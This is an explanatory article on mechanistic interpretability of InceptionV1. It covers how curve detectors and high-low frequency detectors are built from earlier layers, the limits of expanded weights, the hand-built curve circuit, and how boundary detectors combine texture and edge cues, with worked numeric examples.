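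Thin streaks run through the triangle, however, where a barely visible change in orientation or curvature moves the activation by several standard deviations. The OpenAI team therefore calls the curve detectors "fragile and non-robust" and finds the same problem in other neuron families, as early as the Gabor-like neurons of conv2d1.

These swings appeared when the team varied only two properties of a clean drawing. Altering every pixel freely could probably produce much larger swings, although the team did not search for them. Over many arcs, the response of 3b:379 follows orientation well, but two arcs that look identical to a person may produce quite different values, which limits what one can infer from a single activation. The neuron can be sensitive to tiny changes in shape even though it tolerates large changes in colour or radius.

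### Curves, straight lines and angles

These neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii, so they may not be detecting curves at all. A straight edge is a curve of infinite radius, and the neurons respond partially to edges within a narrow band of orientations. Perhaps they respond to any shape that contains an edge at the right angle, as arcs do.

To test this, the team drew angles and varied how wide they opened and which way they pointed. The responses formed two lines on the heat map. Along each line, one arm of the angle was aligned with the preferred curve's tangent. The response was strongest where the two lines met, at the angle most like the preferred curve.

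The team then rounded the corner in stages until the angle became an arc. The peak response rose at every stage, and the space between the two lines on the heat map filled in to form the triangle seen with curves. So a matching edge is enough for a weak response, but the neuron responds more strongly the more the whole shape resembles an arc.

Symmetry also distinguishes curves from lines. A straight line looks the same after half a turn, but an arc that bulged upwards then bulges downwards. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder on layer 3b's responses to photographs together with rotated and mirrored copies of them. Each learned feature has a separate set of neuron strengths for each rotation, which shows the angle after which the pattern repeats. The pattern repeated only after 360 degrees for the curve features,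 but also after 180 degrees for a line feature. These features may combine several neurons, but they show that the layer distinguishes which way a curve bulges.

### Combing

The optimized images also contain short lines that stick out from the arc at right angles, both inwards and outwards, like the teeth of a comb. Curve detectors respond slightly more when these lines are present, an effect the team calls combing. Combing also occurs in the curve detectors of many other networks, including some trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places.

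The team offers several explanations and does not favour any of them:

- Many curved objects have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face.
- The lines may help the network use curve detectors to recognise fur.
- The neuron may respond to a strong difference in orientation between the curve and its surroundings, and perpendicular lines differ from it more than a plain background does.
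- Combing may be a side effect of a convenient way to wire the circuit.

The last explanation is that curve detectors respond to perpendicular lines as a side effect of having to distinguish a single line from a texture of parallel stripes. A curve detector could do this by taking some excitation from detectors of perpendicular edges beside the arc. Lines inhibit the conv2d1 edge detectors perpendicular to them, so stripes parallel to the arc would silence these detectors and remove the excitation. The advantage is that this inhibition is limited, because silencing a neuron can remove only what it was contributing. Actual perpendicular lines would excite the curve detector through the same connections, even if the network has no use for that response.

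Line detectors also show combing, as does nearly every shape detector that builds on lines. This makes explanations specific to wheels and clocks less convincing on their own, and the networks trained on places make fur a less obvious cause. Combing could still have several causes. The team suggests checking whether it persists in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which might show whether it is useful to the network or a by-product.

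### Tracing curves with the neurons

If the ten neurons track curves, their activity should be enough to find the curves in a picture. The team built a prototype that traces the curve detectors' activations back to the previous layer and draws the result as a line image. It picked out lines and curves clearly, but combing added unwanted strokes at right angles to them. The team thinks editing the circuit could remove these strokes.

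Another version produces an equation instead of an image. It adjusts the few numbers that define a spline, a type of smooth curve, until the spline fits the curve in the picture. The team combined this with groups of neurons that respond to butterflies, which they found by jointly analysing activations on many butterfly photographs. The combined program could locate a butterfly in a new image and fit splines to it.

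The team did not measure the prototype's error rate or compare it in detail with existing curve-tracing software, and they expect specialised algorithms to do better. The prototype does show that the neurons' activity carries usable information about where curves lie.

### Curve neurons from conv2d2 to 4a

Curve neurons appear in four consecutive layers, and 3b is the third. To compare whole families, the team used radial tuning curves, which plot each neuron's response around a circle. The direction from the centre gives the orientation of the drawn arc, and the distance gives the activation. A neuron that responds to a single range of orientations appears as one petal.

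The earliest family, in conv2d2, has two types of neuron. Concentric-curve neurons respond to several small nested arcs with the same orientation but different radii. The team believes these neurons give later curve detectors some of their tolerance for differences in radius. Combed-edge neurons respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out of it at right angles. They also respond to curves, and the team thinks they contribute to the combing in later layers.

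Neurons in conv2d2 have a second, weaker petal opposite the first, so they also respond a little to a curve turned by 180 degrees. The team calls these extra responses echoes. The curve detectors in 3a resemble those in 3b in many ways but still have echoes, which the ten neurons in 3b lack.

Receptive field size may be part of the reason. An arc with a radius of 60 pixels departs from a straight line by less than one pixel across the 19-pixel field of a conv2d2 neuron, so it looks almost the same when turned upside down. The same arc departs by about 8 pixels across the 59-pixel field of 3a and about 21 pixels across the 91-pixel field of 3b. This can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier neurons respond best to smaller curves, which bend more within the same space.

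In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use a method, which Cammarata helped develop, that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few groups of directions instead of single directions. When they rotated a drawn arc through all orientations, one group stayed active throughout, and its output traced a closed loop. They conclude that individual curve detectors are slices of a single continuous representation of orientation.

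They then split this loop into waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn. If θ is the orientation of the arc, the waves have the form

$$\cos\big(\omega(\theta-\varphi_\omega)\big),\qquad \omega=1,2,3,\dots$$

where φ sets the position of the peak. The first three waves held 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The wave with ω = 1 reverses its sign when the curve turns by 180 degrees, so it distinguishes a curve from its opposite. The wave with ω = 2 has the same value for both. Fel and colleagues argue that curve neurons whose response repeats every 180 degrees are reading from this second wave. A neuron that combines the two waves could have one large petal and a smaller one opposite, which is the shape of an echo.

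Any smooth response to orientation can be written as such a sum, so finding the waves proves little by itself. Fel and colleagues therefore compared the result with a random baseline and found a clear difference. The single group is weaker evidence for their broader conclusion, because their method favours grouped directions by design. The layer may still pass orientation to later layers through separate neurons, each responding to its own range of orientations.

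In 4a, the next layer, the network builds complex shapes such as spirals and begins to represent three-dimensional geometry. Some neurons there still respond to curves, but the team thinks most of them are better described by the objects they detect. Neuron 4a:406, for example, responds to upward-facing curves and to curves at two other angles. Photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, where the rim forms an ellipse. The team therefore describes it as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, but acknowledges that whether to describe a neuron in this layer by shape or by object is partly a judgement call.

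## How the weights compute a curve

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their strong input from two kinds of neuron in the previous layer, mixed3a. One kind detects straight lines, and the other, which the OpenAI team calls an early curve, is a smaller and cruder curve detector. Both take input from detectors of shorter lines and tiny curves in conv2d2, which in turn take input from the edge filters of the first two layers. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues traced the whole computation from the curve detectors back to the pixels, then built a second network by hand that follows the same steps.

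*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes how researchers traced the circuit. They chose a neuron and drew a grid of its strongest connections to an earlier layer. After repeating this for many neurons, they sorted the earlier neurons into families and followed the families' connections back to the input. This gave them a schematic of the circuit with a few families in each layer.

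### From pixels to early curves

Gabor filters come in pairs with opposite signs, so if *g* is one filter's weighted sum before the ReLU, its partner computes −*g*. A complex Gabor neuron in conv2d1 adds the two outputs:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(g)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-g)=|g|$$

In the real network, the pairs match only roughly, and a pooling step separates the two layers. Later stages still receive an edge signal that depends little on which side is lighter. This helps explain why a curve detector can respond to a dark plate on a white cloth as well as to a white plate on a dark cloth.

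The line detectors in conv2d2 then combine edges that lie in a row. A horizontal line detector, for example, has positive weights from the horizontal complex Gabor neuron at the left, middle and right of its 3×3 grid.

Mixed3a repeats the step with longer pieces. An early curve detector for the top of an arch has positive weights from rising lines on its left, level lines in the middle and falling lines on its right. Each of these lines follows the curve's tangent, which is its direction at that point. At every stage of the circuit, the weights from a simpler shape are positive wherever that shape matches the tangent of the larger one.

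### From early curves to curve detectors

The connection between one early curve and one curve detector is a 5×5 grid of weights. Neighbouring positions in the grid are 8 pixels apart in the image, so the grid spans 32 pixels from the first position to the last. The early curve at each position has a receptive field of up to 59 pixels.

Olah and colleagues report that when the early curve has the same orientation as the curve detector, the strong positive weights in these grids form a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. This layout makes sense because any short piece of a large arc looks like a small arc pointing in nearly the same direction. An arc in the right place therefore activates early curves along its length, and each excites the curve detector.

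If the early curve is turned slightly away from the detector's orientation, the weights are still positive along the curve, but they are stronger on the side where the two align better. For instance, early curves that lean left would excite an arch-shaped detector more on its left side. If the early curve has the opposite orientation, the weights are negative all along the curve.

The preferred arc bends only slightly across the grid. An arc with a radius of 60 pixels drops by only about 2 pixels between the centre of the grid and its edge, which is a quarter of the distance between neighbouring grid positions. Its tangent turns by about 15 degrees over the same stretch. Much of the information about the bend must therefore come from which early curve neurons fire at each position, and less from exactly where the positive weights lie.

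Line detectors in mixed3a contribute in a similar way, with positive weights where the line runs along the curve's tangent. A straight edge at the right orientation matches part of this pattern, and so does one arm of an angle. *Curve Detectors* therefore treats the weak responses to edges and angles as a natural extension of the algorithm, not a separate function.

### A worked example

A small example shows how the excitation and the inhibition work together. Its numbers are invented, and it bends the curve far more tightly than the real weights do. The curve detector prefers an arch and has inputs from only two early curves, one for arches and one for cups, which are arches turned upside down. Its weights from the early arch are

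$$W_{\text{arch}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0&0\\0&2&2&2&0\\2&0&0&0&2\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{cup}}=-\tfrac12\,W_{\text{arch}}$$

so the early cup has a weight of −1 at the same five positions. The bias is −10.

Suppose the grid contains one of three shapes. The matching arch covers all five positions. A horizontal line along the second row covers three, as does a cup with its lowest part along the second row and its ends in the first. Wherever the arch or cup passes, the early neuron that matches it fires at 10 and the one for the opposite shape fires at 2. This weaker response imitates the echoes of the real mixed3a neurons. The straight line activates both early neurons at 4.

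| Shape | Positions covered | From the early arch | From the early cup | Total with bias | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching arch | 5 | 5 × 10 × 2 = 100 | 5 × 2 × (−1) = −10 | 80 | 80 |
| Straight line | 3 | 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 | 3 × 4 × (−1) = −12 | 2 | 2 |
| Opposing cup | 3 | 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 | 3 × 10 × (−1) = −30 | −28 | 0 |

Without the inhibitory weights, the outputs would be 90 for the arch, 14 for the line and 2 for the cup. Inhibition reduces the response to the arch by only about a tenth, but it nearly eliminates the response to the line and removes the echo from the cup. Similar inhibition may explain why the real curve detectors in mixed3b have no echoes, although the early curves that feed them do. The three totals before the ReLU rank in the same order as those of 3b:379 on photographs.

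### Reading weights through the bottleneck

InceptionV1 does not store the 5×5 grids between early curves and curve detectors. Researchers have to calculate them. All 30 of the curve-related features that Dynamically Typed counts in mixed3b are in the layer's 5×5 branch, which first compresses the 256 channels of mixed3a into 32. Let $U_{mc}$ be the 1×1 weight from channel *c* of mixed3a to compressed channel *m*, and $V_k(i,j,m)$ the 5×5 weight from that compressed channel to neuron *k*. The branch computes

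$$z_m(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_m+\sum_c U_{mc}\,a'_c(x,y)\Big),\qquad a_k(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_k+\sum_{i,j}\sum_{m}V_k(i,j,m)\,z_m(x+i,y+j)\Big)$$

An early curve can reach the curve detector through any of the 32 compressed channels. If one ignores the ReLU inside $z_m$, the total connection is the product of the two weights on each route, added up over all the routes:

$$w_k(i,j,c)=\sum_{m=1}^{32}V_k(i,j,m)\,U_{mc}$$

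*Visualizing Weights* calls these products expanded weights. To compute them, the team removed each non-linear step or replaced it with the closest linear one, then had software compute the gradient, which is how much the later neuron changes when the earlier one changes slightly. This avoided multiplying the matrices explicitly.

The analysis skipped the compressed channels because they are hard to interpret. These 32 channels carry the information of 256, so many respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The wider layer before them contains neurons with recognisable functions, and weights from those neurons are much easier to understand.

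An expanded weight can misrepresent the effect of inhibition because it ignores the ReLU on the compressed channel. Suppose a compressed channel has a weight of −1 from an opposing early curve, and the curve detector has a weight of +1 from that channel. The expanded weight is −1. If the opposing early curve fires at 5 and nothing else does, the curve detector's input calculated from the expanded weight is −5. But the channel's actual output is ReLU(−5) = 0, so the curve detector receives nothing. The opposing curve can cancel excitation that arrives through the same channel, but it cannot reduce the detector's input any further.

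If the early curve instead excites the channel and the channel inhibits the curve detector, the expanded weight is still −1, but the detector does receive −5. The expanded weights therefore cannot distinguish the two arrangements. In photographs, opposing curves produced lower values in 3b:379 than crops with no curve, which suggests that at least some of its inhibition does lower its value.

The problem can be much worse across a full layer. The object boundary detectors in mixed3b respond to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction. Some texture neurons in conv2d2 therefore excite them in one arrangement and inhibit them in the other. When Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights out over both layers, the two effects cancelled, and neurons with a strong influence appeared to have almost none. They suggest instead taking the gradient on a particular image, or finding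 the largest gradient any image can produce.

The bottleneck also makes it harder to tell what the small weights do. Each curve detector has 6,400 expanded weights but only 800 weights of its own, in the 5×5 filter (25 positions times 32 channels). It shares the 1×1 weights with the other 95 neurons in the branch. Training therefore can't adjust each expanded weight separately, and some of the small ones may be side effects of shared weights that are useful to other neurons.

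### The hand-built network

Chris Olah wrote the first version of the artificial network, and Cammarata extended it for *Curve Circuits*. In the conference slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) calls it a clean-room reimplementation, meaning one made without copying the trained weights. A small Python program set the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, from edge filters up to curve detectors.

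*200 COP in MI*, Neel Nanda's list of open problems in image-model interpretability, describes the curve circuit as having roughly 50,000 parameters. A short program can set that many weights because most are rotated copies of one another.

The team showed both networks the same drawn arcs, at varying radii and orientations, and recorded the activations of the curve neurons. Across the range tested, the hand-built neurons approximated the originals, but they lack the same tolerance for different colours and textures. The rebuild covers the part of the circuit that deals with shape. Cammarata had also studied how InceptionV1's shape neurons gradually take in more texture and colour information from layer to layer. Nanda lists adding colour to the rebuilt circuit as an open problem.

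Nanda also writes that the team inserted the hand-coded neurons into InceptionV1 and "(mostly)" recovered its original performance. That would be a harder test than drawn arcs, because the later layers would have to work with the artificial signal on real photographs. But Nanda gives no figure, is reporting other people's work, and says that image models are outside his area of expertise. Also, the curve detectors are ten of the 480 neurons in mixed3b, and if removing them barely hurts the network, recovering most of the lost performance is weak evidence that the replacements are good.

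### What the rebuild proves

The rebuild shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to make a network respond to drawn arcs much as InceptionV1 does. The algorithm builds lines from edges, early curves from lines, and curve detectors from both.

Rabiza goes further and concludes that the team's decomposition "accurately reflects the mechanistic organization" of the trained circuit. Similar responses alone can't establish this, because different constructions can detect curves. *From Neural Units to Constant Curvature Representations of Contour Shape* describes a model from vision science whose curve filters, called arclets, each consist of three Gabor filters placed along a common circle. The arclets come in six sizes, and each size has six amounts of turning in either direction and one version for straight lines. Arclets combine edges into curves without a layer of lines or early curves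 in between.

InceptionV1's own weights are better evidence than the rebuild that it uses the proposed algorithm, because the tangent layout and the inhibition from opposing curves are visible in them. The rebuild shows that these large weights are enough to produce most of the behaviour seen on drawn arcs.

Neither shows that the small weights do nothing. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much those weights contribute. Their effect is hard to guess because it depends on whether their inputs tend to fire together in a consistent pattern. Suppose that 6,000 of a neuron's 6,400 expanded weights are each a fiftieth as strong as a typical large weight, and that all the inputs are equally active. If the signs of the small weights are random, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 1.5 large weights ($\sqrt{6000}/50$), but if they all push in the same direction, they add up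 to 120 large weights.

Plain drawings are a poor way to find such a pattern because they contain little of the texture and colour that many neurons in mixed3a respond to. The small weights could make almost no difference on drawings but matter on photographs. They might provide the tolerance for colour and texture that the artificial neurons lack, serve a weak second function, or do nothing useful.

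Testing this requires changing the trained network. The simplest experiment would be to set the small weights to zero and compare the curve detectors' responses to photographs before and after. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, is more thorough. The researcher replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the network's behaviour changes, the explanation is incomplete. Nanda lists applying this method to the curve circuit as another open problem. He expects it to take considerable conceptual work, because precisely controlled images are much harder to create than the inputs the method was designed for.

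Olah describes an edit to a different circuit in the trained InceptionV1 network. Removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. This kind of result is direct evidence about what InceptionV1 does, because the edit changed only one part of the network.

The rebuild also follows the team's division of the layer into neurons, so it does not cover the additional curve features that Gorton found, which are visible only in combinations of neurons.

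### Circles, spirals and tilted rims

Later neurons that connect strongly to curve detectors respond to shapes that contain curves. Olah and colleagues also found that the weights are arranged as one would expect, although many small weights could together carry a weak second signal that goes unnoticed.

A circle detector combines curves in much the same way that a curve detector combines smaller pieces. A circle has an arch above its centre, a cup below it, and curves that bulge outwards on the left and right. So a circle detector can have positive weights from each curve neuron on the side that curve bulges towards.

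Swapping the sides, so that the cup is above the centre and the arch is below it, puts the two curves back to back. The team calls neurons that respond to curves facing away from the centre "evolutes". An S-shape joins two opposing curves end to end, and a spiral resembles a circle whose curves get further from the centre as they go round. These detectors can all use the same curve neurons, differing only in the positions of their weights.

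InceptionV1 starts combining curves into shapes such as circles and spirals without using its final curve detectors. Small circle detectors in mixed3a take input from the tiny curve detectors in conv2d2 and from that layer's one primitive circle detector. The detectors for larger circles, spirals and S-shapes are in mixed3b, the same layer as the ten curve detectors. They cannot take input from detectors in their own layer, so they use the curve detectors in mixed3a instead.

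The tilted-circle neuron 4a:406 is in mixed4a, the first layer that can use the output of the ten curve detectors. The rim of a cup seen at a slant is nearly flat along the front and back and tightly bent at the two ends. Because the curve detectors respond to a wide range of radii, a single detector's activation doesn't reliably show whether a curve is nearly flat or tightly bent. The neuron therefore probably has to distinguish a tilted rim from a circle seen face on mainly by the relative positions of the differently oriented curves.

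## High-low frequency detectors and the object boundaries they help to find

Curve detectors are unsurprising in a vision network, because neuroscientists had already found similar cells in animals and it is easy to guess how a network could build them from edges. This raises the worry that researchers can explain only features they already had in mind. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) addresses this worry by describing a family of neurons that the OpenAI team had not expected. Fifteen of the 256 neurons in mixed3a fire when a fine pattern lies on one side of the receptive field and a smooth or coarse pattern on the other. This often happens where a bird in sharp focus meets a blurred background.

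### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats over a given distance. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels have ten times the frequency of stripes that repeat every 40 pixels. The Fourier transform rewrites any image as a sum of waves with different frequencies and directions. If *F*(*u*, *v*) describes the wave that repeats *u* times across the image and *v* times down it, the energy at frequency ω is

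$$E(\omega)=\int_0^{2\pi}\big|F(\omega\cos\theta,\ \omega\sin\theta)\big|^2\,d\theta$$

The energy of an image patch at a given frequency adds up all the waves of that frequency, whatever their direction. A patch of gravel or fur has a lot of energy at high frequencies, and an out-of-focus wall has almost none.

A camera lens focuses at one distance, and objects at other distances blur, losing their highest frequencies first. In a photograph of a bird in front of distant trees, the feathers keep their fine detail while the trees turn into soft blotches. A sudden change in frequency across the bird's outline therefore suggests that the two sides lie at different distances.

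This change can mark an outline even where both sides have the same average brightness. Suppose the feathers alternate between +1 and −1, where 0 is medium grey, and the blurred side is 0 throughout. An ordinary edge filter that subtracts the average of one side from the average of the other gets 0 − 0 = 0. To find the outline, a network must first measure how much texture each side has, without letting the light and dark parts cancel.

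The complex Gabor neurons of conv2d1 can do this because they respond with |*g*|, which is positive for both light and dark stripes. If they respond with 1 on the feathers and 0 on the blur, a later neuron that subtracts the blur response from the feather response gets 1. Vision scientists have proposed a similar arrangement for the visual cortex, in which many small subunits feed a boundary detector through a non-linear step.

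### What makes the fifteen neurons fire

The optimized images for these neurons all show a fine pattern on one side and a coarse or smooth one on the other, at an angle that differs from neuron to neuron. When the team added a diversity term to make the images for neuron 3a:136 differ from one another, every image kept this contrast. Some other patterns formed along the boundary, but the team thinks these probably lie outside the neuron's effective receptive field.

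The fine side of the optimized images contains only greens and magentas, perhaps because some of the earlier neurons that detect fine texture also respond slightly to bright green and magenta. The images therefore seem to reflect a small preference for these colours as well as the main preference for texture.

In the photographs that most strongly activate 3a:136, the fine pattern often belongs to an object in focus, such as the metal lattice of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head or the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. But the neuron also fires where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets its shiny screen, and for the text of a watermark.

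The photographs in the article all come from the top of each neuron's activation range. The article has no hand-sorted sample of weaker activations like the one for the curve detector 3b:379, so it is less clear what weak activations of these neurons mean or whether the neurons have a second function.

For a more controlled test, Schubert's team drew images with a fine pattern in one half and a coarse pattern in the other. They rotated the images and separately varied the ratio between the two frequencies, partly to check that the orientation results did not depend on one pair of patterns. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the family covered all 360 degrees.

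Rotating these test images by 180 degrees swaps the fine and coarse sides, so one neuron detects fine texture on the left and a different one detects it on the right. The team calls this difference polarity.

### Two sets of texture neurons

Schubert and colleagues considered two ways the neurons could get their orientation. Neurons in conv2d2 might already detect oriented changes from fine to coarse texture, and mixed3a might only refine them, just as the curve detectors in mixed3b develop from early curves in the previous layer. Alternatively, the conv2d2 neurons might only measure how fine the texture is, and the orientation might come from the spatial arrangement of each mixed3a neuron's positive and negative weights.

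The weights support the second explanation. Most of the conv2d2 neurons with strong connections to 3a:110 either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. The other high-low frequency detectors have the same kind of layout at different angles. They also take input from the same two sets of conv2d2 neurons. One set seems to respond to fine textures in general and the other to coarse ones.

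In each column of the grid, the weights roughly follow the pattern 1, 2, 1. This resembles the Sobel filter, a standard edge filter that programmers use in image processing:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\2&0&-2\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Applied to raw pixels, this filter finds places where the left side is brighter than the right. The mixed3a neurons apply a similar pattern to measurements of texture, so they find places where the left side is finer than the right.

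### Factorizing the weights

To check that the two sets were real and to describe them more simply, the team used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). This method approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns. Let $w_k(i,j,c)$ be the weight from channel *c* of conv2d2 to detector *k* at position (*i*, *j*) of the grid. With two patterns, or factors, the approximation is

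$$w_k(i,j,c)\approx s^{H}_k(i,j)\,h_c+s^{L}_k(i,j)\,l_c,\qquad h_c\ge 0,\quad l_c\ge 0$$

The list *h* gives the strength of every conv2d2 neuron in the first factor, and *l* does the same for the second. All the detectors share these two lists, but each has its own spatial weights, $s^H_k$ and $s^L_k$, which give the effect of each factor at each position.

Ordinary NMF allows no negative numbers anywhere. The team used a one-sided version that applies this rule only to the channel lists, so the spatial weights can still excite the detector in one place and inhibit it in another. A tiny invented example has two positions, left and right, and four channels. The first two channels detect fine texture and the last two detect coarse texture:

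$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}4&2&-2&-2\\-4&-2&2&2\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{weights}}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{spatial}}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{channels}}$$

The top row of the weights is for the left position and equals 2 times the fine list (2, 1, 0, 0) minus 2 times the coarse list (0, 0, 1, 1).

The second row of weights is the first with the signs reversed, so a method that allowed negative channel strengths would need only one factor, (2, 1, −1, −1). The sign rule splits this factor into two. Finding two factors for the real neurons therefore proves little. The split between fine-texture detectors in one factor and coarse-texture detectors in the other is more informative, because nothing in the method refers to frequency.

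The approximation also describes the connections with far fewer numbers. They pass through mixed3a's 3×3 branch, so each detector has 9 × 192 = 1,728 weights from conv2d2, and six detectors have 10,368. With two factors, the approximation uses 18 spatial weights per detector and two lists of 192 shared by all six, or 492 numbers in total. Schubert and colleagues do not say how closely these reproduce the original weights.

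They applied the method to the weights from conv2d2 and from conv2d1, one layer earlier. The table gives the strengths of the five leading neurons in each factor.

| Earlier layer | High-frequency factor | Low-frequency factor |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 |
| conv2d1 | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

The overall scale of a factor is arbitrary, because doubling the channel strengths and halving the spatial weights leaves their product unchanged. But channel strengths can be compared within a factor. The high-frequency factor depends more on its first one or two neurons, while the low-frequency factor spreads its weight more evenly.

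An image optimized for the first factor shows a generic fine pattern, and one optimized for the second shows a generic coarse one. The team then tested the factors on single-frequency images, with wavelengths from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it, and rotated the patterns. The first factor responded to high frequencies and the second to low ones, and both mostly ignored orientation. The factors are therefore unlikely to detect only a few specific textures.

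The spatial weights of the two factors are nearly opposite. On one side of a detector's receptive field, fine texture excites the detector and coarse texture inhibits it by about the same amount, and on the other side these effects are reversed.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector prefers fine texture on the left. The numbers here are invented, but the layout imitates the real one. The detector's spatial weights for the high-frequency factor are those of the Sobel filter above, its weights for the low-frequency factor are the same with the signs reversed, and its bias is −12.

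At a position with fine texture, the high-frequency factor is 5 and the low-frequency factor is 1. At a position with coarse texture, the values are reversed. Both factors are 3 at a position that straddles the boundary and 0 on flat grey.

| Pattern | From the high-frequency factor | From the low-frequency factor | Total with bias | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, coarse right | 4 × 5 − 4 × 1 = 16 | −4 × 1 + 4 × 5 = 16 | 20 | 20 |
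| The same, turned by 45° | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| The same, turned by 90° | 0 | 0 | −12 | 0 |
| The same, turned by 180° | −16 | −16 | −44 | 0 |
| Fine texture everywhere | 0 | 0 | −12 | 0 |
| Fine left, flat grey right | 4 × 5 = 20 | −4 × 1 = −4 | 4 | 4 |

The first four rows form a small tuning curve. The response falls as the pattern rotates and disappears when the boundary is perpendicular to the preferred orientation, even though neither factor is selective for orientation. The detector also does not respond to texture that covers the whole field, because the excitation on one side cancels the inhibition on the other.

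The last row shows why a second factor is useful. Fine texture beside flat grey gives the detector only half as much input as fine texture beside a coarse pattern. After the bias is applied, the detector's output is 4 beside flat grey, compared with 20 beside the coarse pattern.

### How far to trust the factors

The factorization uses expanded weights, which ignore the ReLU inside the bottleneck. For conv2d1, it also ignores the ReLUs of conv2d2. Schubert and colleagues concede that this is not a great approximation of the network's behaviour, but they use it to get a reasonable idea of how changing an earlier neuron would affect a later one.

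The bottleneck may make the factors look cleaner, because it first combines the conv2d2 channels into a smaller number and then arranges those in space, much as the factorization does. However, the team found similar factors in networks without this bottleneck, and the bottleneck in Szegedy and colleagues' design has 96 channels, which leaves room for many more than two patterns.

Some neurons don't fit the two factors neatly. One of them, conv2d2:181, responds to a contrast between textures, so it already has a spatial structure. The weights from conv2d2:181 to the detector 3a:70 follow the pattern of the high-frequency factor, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. If 3a:70 used the spatial structure of conv2d2:181, these weights should instead form a solid positive stripe down the middle, where the contrast would lie. The team suggests that conv2d2:181 may simply respond more strongly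 to fine patterns.

The explanation is based on the weights and the responses to test images. The article describes no attempt to rebuild the neurons by hand, as the team did for the curve detectors, or to change the weights and check the prediction. The mechanism is simpler than the curve circuit, though, and the two factors behaved as expected on images that were not used to find them.

### Frequency changes without an object boundary

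High-low frequency detectors often fire at the edge of an object, but they are not boundary detectors because they can also fire within an object. The MP3 player's brushed metal and screen differ in frequency but belong to the same object. Printed text likewise has much finer detail than the margin beside it, though both are on one sheet of paper.

Object boundaries can also lack a change in frequency. Two books side by side on a shelf may be equally in focus and equally smooth, so a high-low frequency detector would have little to respond to. A network therefore needs to combine this cue with others to find boundaries.

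Detecting blur over a wider area may also require larger detectors. The 3×3 branch of mixed3a has a receptive field of at most 43 pixels, which leaves only about 20 pixels for each side of the boundary. The OpenAI team found larger high-low frequency detectors in mixed4a, including 4a:93 and 4a:245.

### How mixed3b combines the cues

Object boundary detectors appear in mixed3b, one layer after the fifteen neurons. Their optimized images look much like those of edge or curve detectors, and some of their strongest input weights come from edge detectors. But they also respond to other signs of a boundary between objects.

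Neuron 3b:345, for example, detects vertical boundaries. It has a vertical line of positive weights from high-low frequency detectors, and it is also excited by detectors for edges, colour contrasts and line endings. Line endings are a plausible cue because the lines of a background, such as the slats of a fence, stop where an object in front hides them. Since the neuron adds up its inputs, a strong change in texture can make up for a weak difference in brightness.

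3b:345 responds about equally whichever side is textured, because it has similar positive weights from the detectors for fine texture on the left and on the right. In the worked example, these two detectors would respond with 20 and 0 to one arrangement and with 0 and 20 to the other, so their sum is 20 either way.

The ReLU in mixed3a makes this possible. Without it, the second detector would pass on its negative value, and the two would cancel exactly, apart from the bias. This cancellation is why Voss and colleagues found that multiplying out the weights from conv2d2 to the boundary detectors hid the influence of texture neurons. For the same reason, the network needs a separate layer for high-low frequency detectors, since a boundary detector that took its input straight from the two texture factors could respond to only one polarity.

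The team shows the same arrangement in the boundary detectors 3b:151, 3b:368 and 3b:376. When they grouped the high-low frequency detectors by boundary angle, ignoring polarity, the weights within each group were very similar.

### Inhibition as evidence of continuity

High-low frequency detectors also inhibit some neurons in mixed3b. The team's example is 3b:314, which detects a double boundary. A frequency change at a certain angle strongly excites it in some places, but a frequency change inhibits it where the object should continue without a break.

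Suppose a neuron detects vertical poles. It has a weight of +2 for a vertical boundary on the left, +2 for one on the right, and −3 for one in the middle. If each boundary supplies a signal of 10, a smooth pole gives 20 + 20 = 40. A row of thin bars also has a boundary in the middle, so it gives only 40 − 30 = 10. Without the inhibition, the neuron would respond equally to both.

The inhibition can only reduce the neuron's activation. If there is no frequency change in the middle, the high-low frequency detectors there are inactive and contribute nothing, so the neuron still needs its boundaries on both sides to fire.

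To find out where the high-low frequency detectors matter most, Schubert and colleagues ranked the 480 neurons of mixed3b by the strength of their connections to the whole family. Their measure was the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

$$\lVert w_k\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{15}\sum_{i,j}w_k(i,j,d)^2}$$

where *d* runs over the fifteen detectors. Eight of the top twenty neurons take part in some form of boundary detection. The team concludes that this is by far the main use of high-low frequency detectors, and suspects that it is the reason training produced them.

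The count supports this only in part, since twelve of the twenty neurons do something else. High-low frequency detectors also contribute to detectors of bumps, divots, lines and curves, and connect strongly to 3b:365, which detects an hourglass shape, and 3b:276, which responds when the texture in the centre differs from the texture around it. Eight out of twenty would still be a high share if boundary detectors are rare in the layer. If they made up a tenth of it, for instance, we would expect only two among the twenty.

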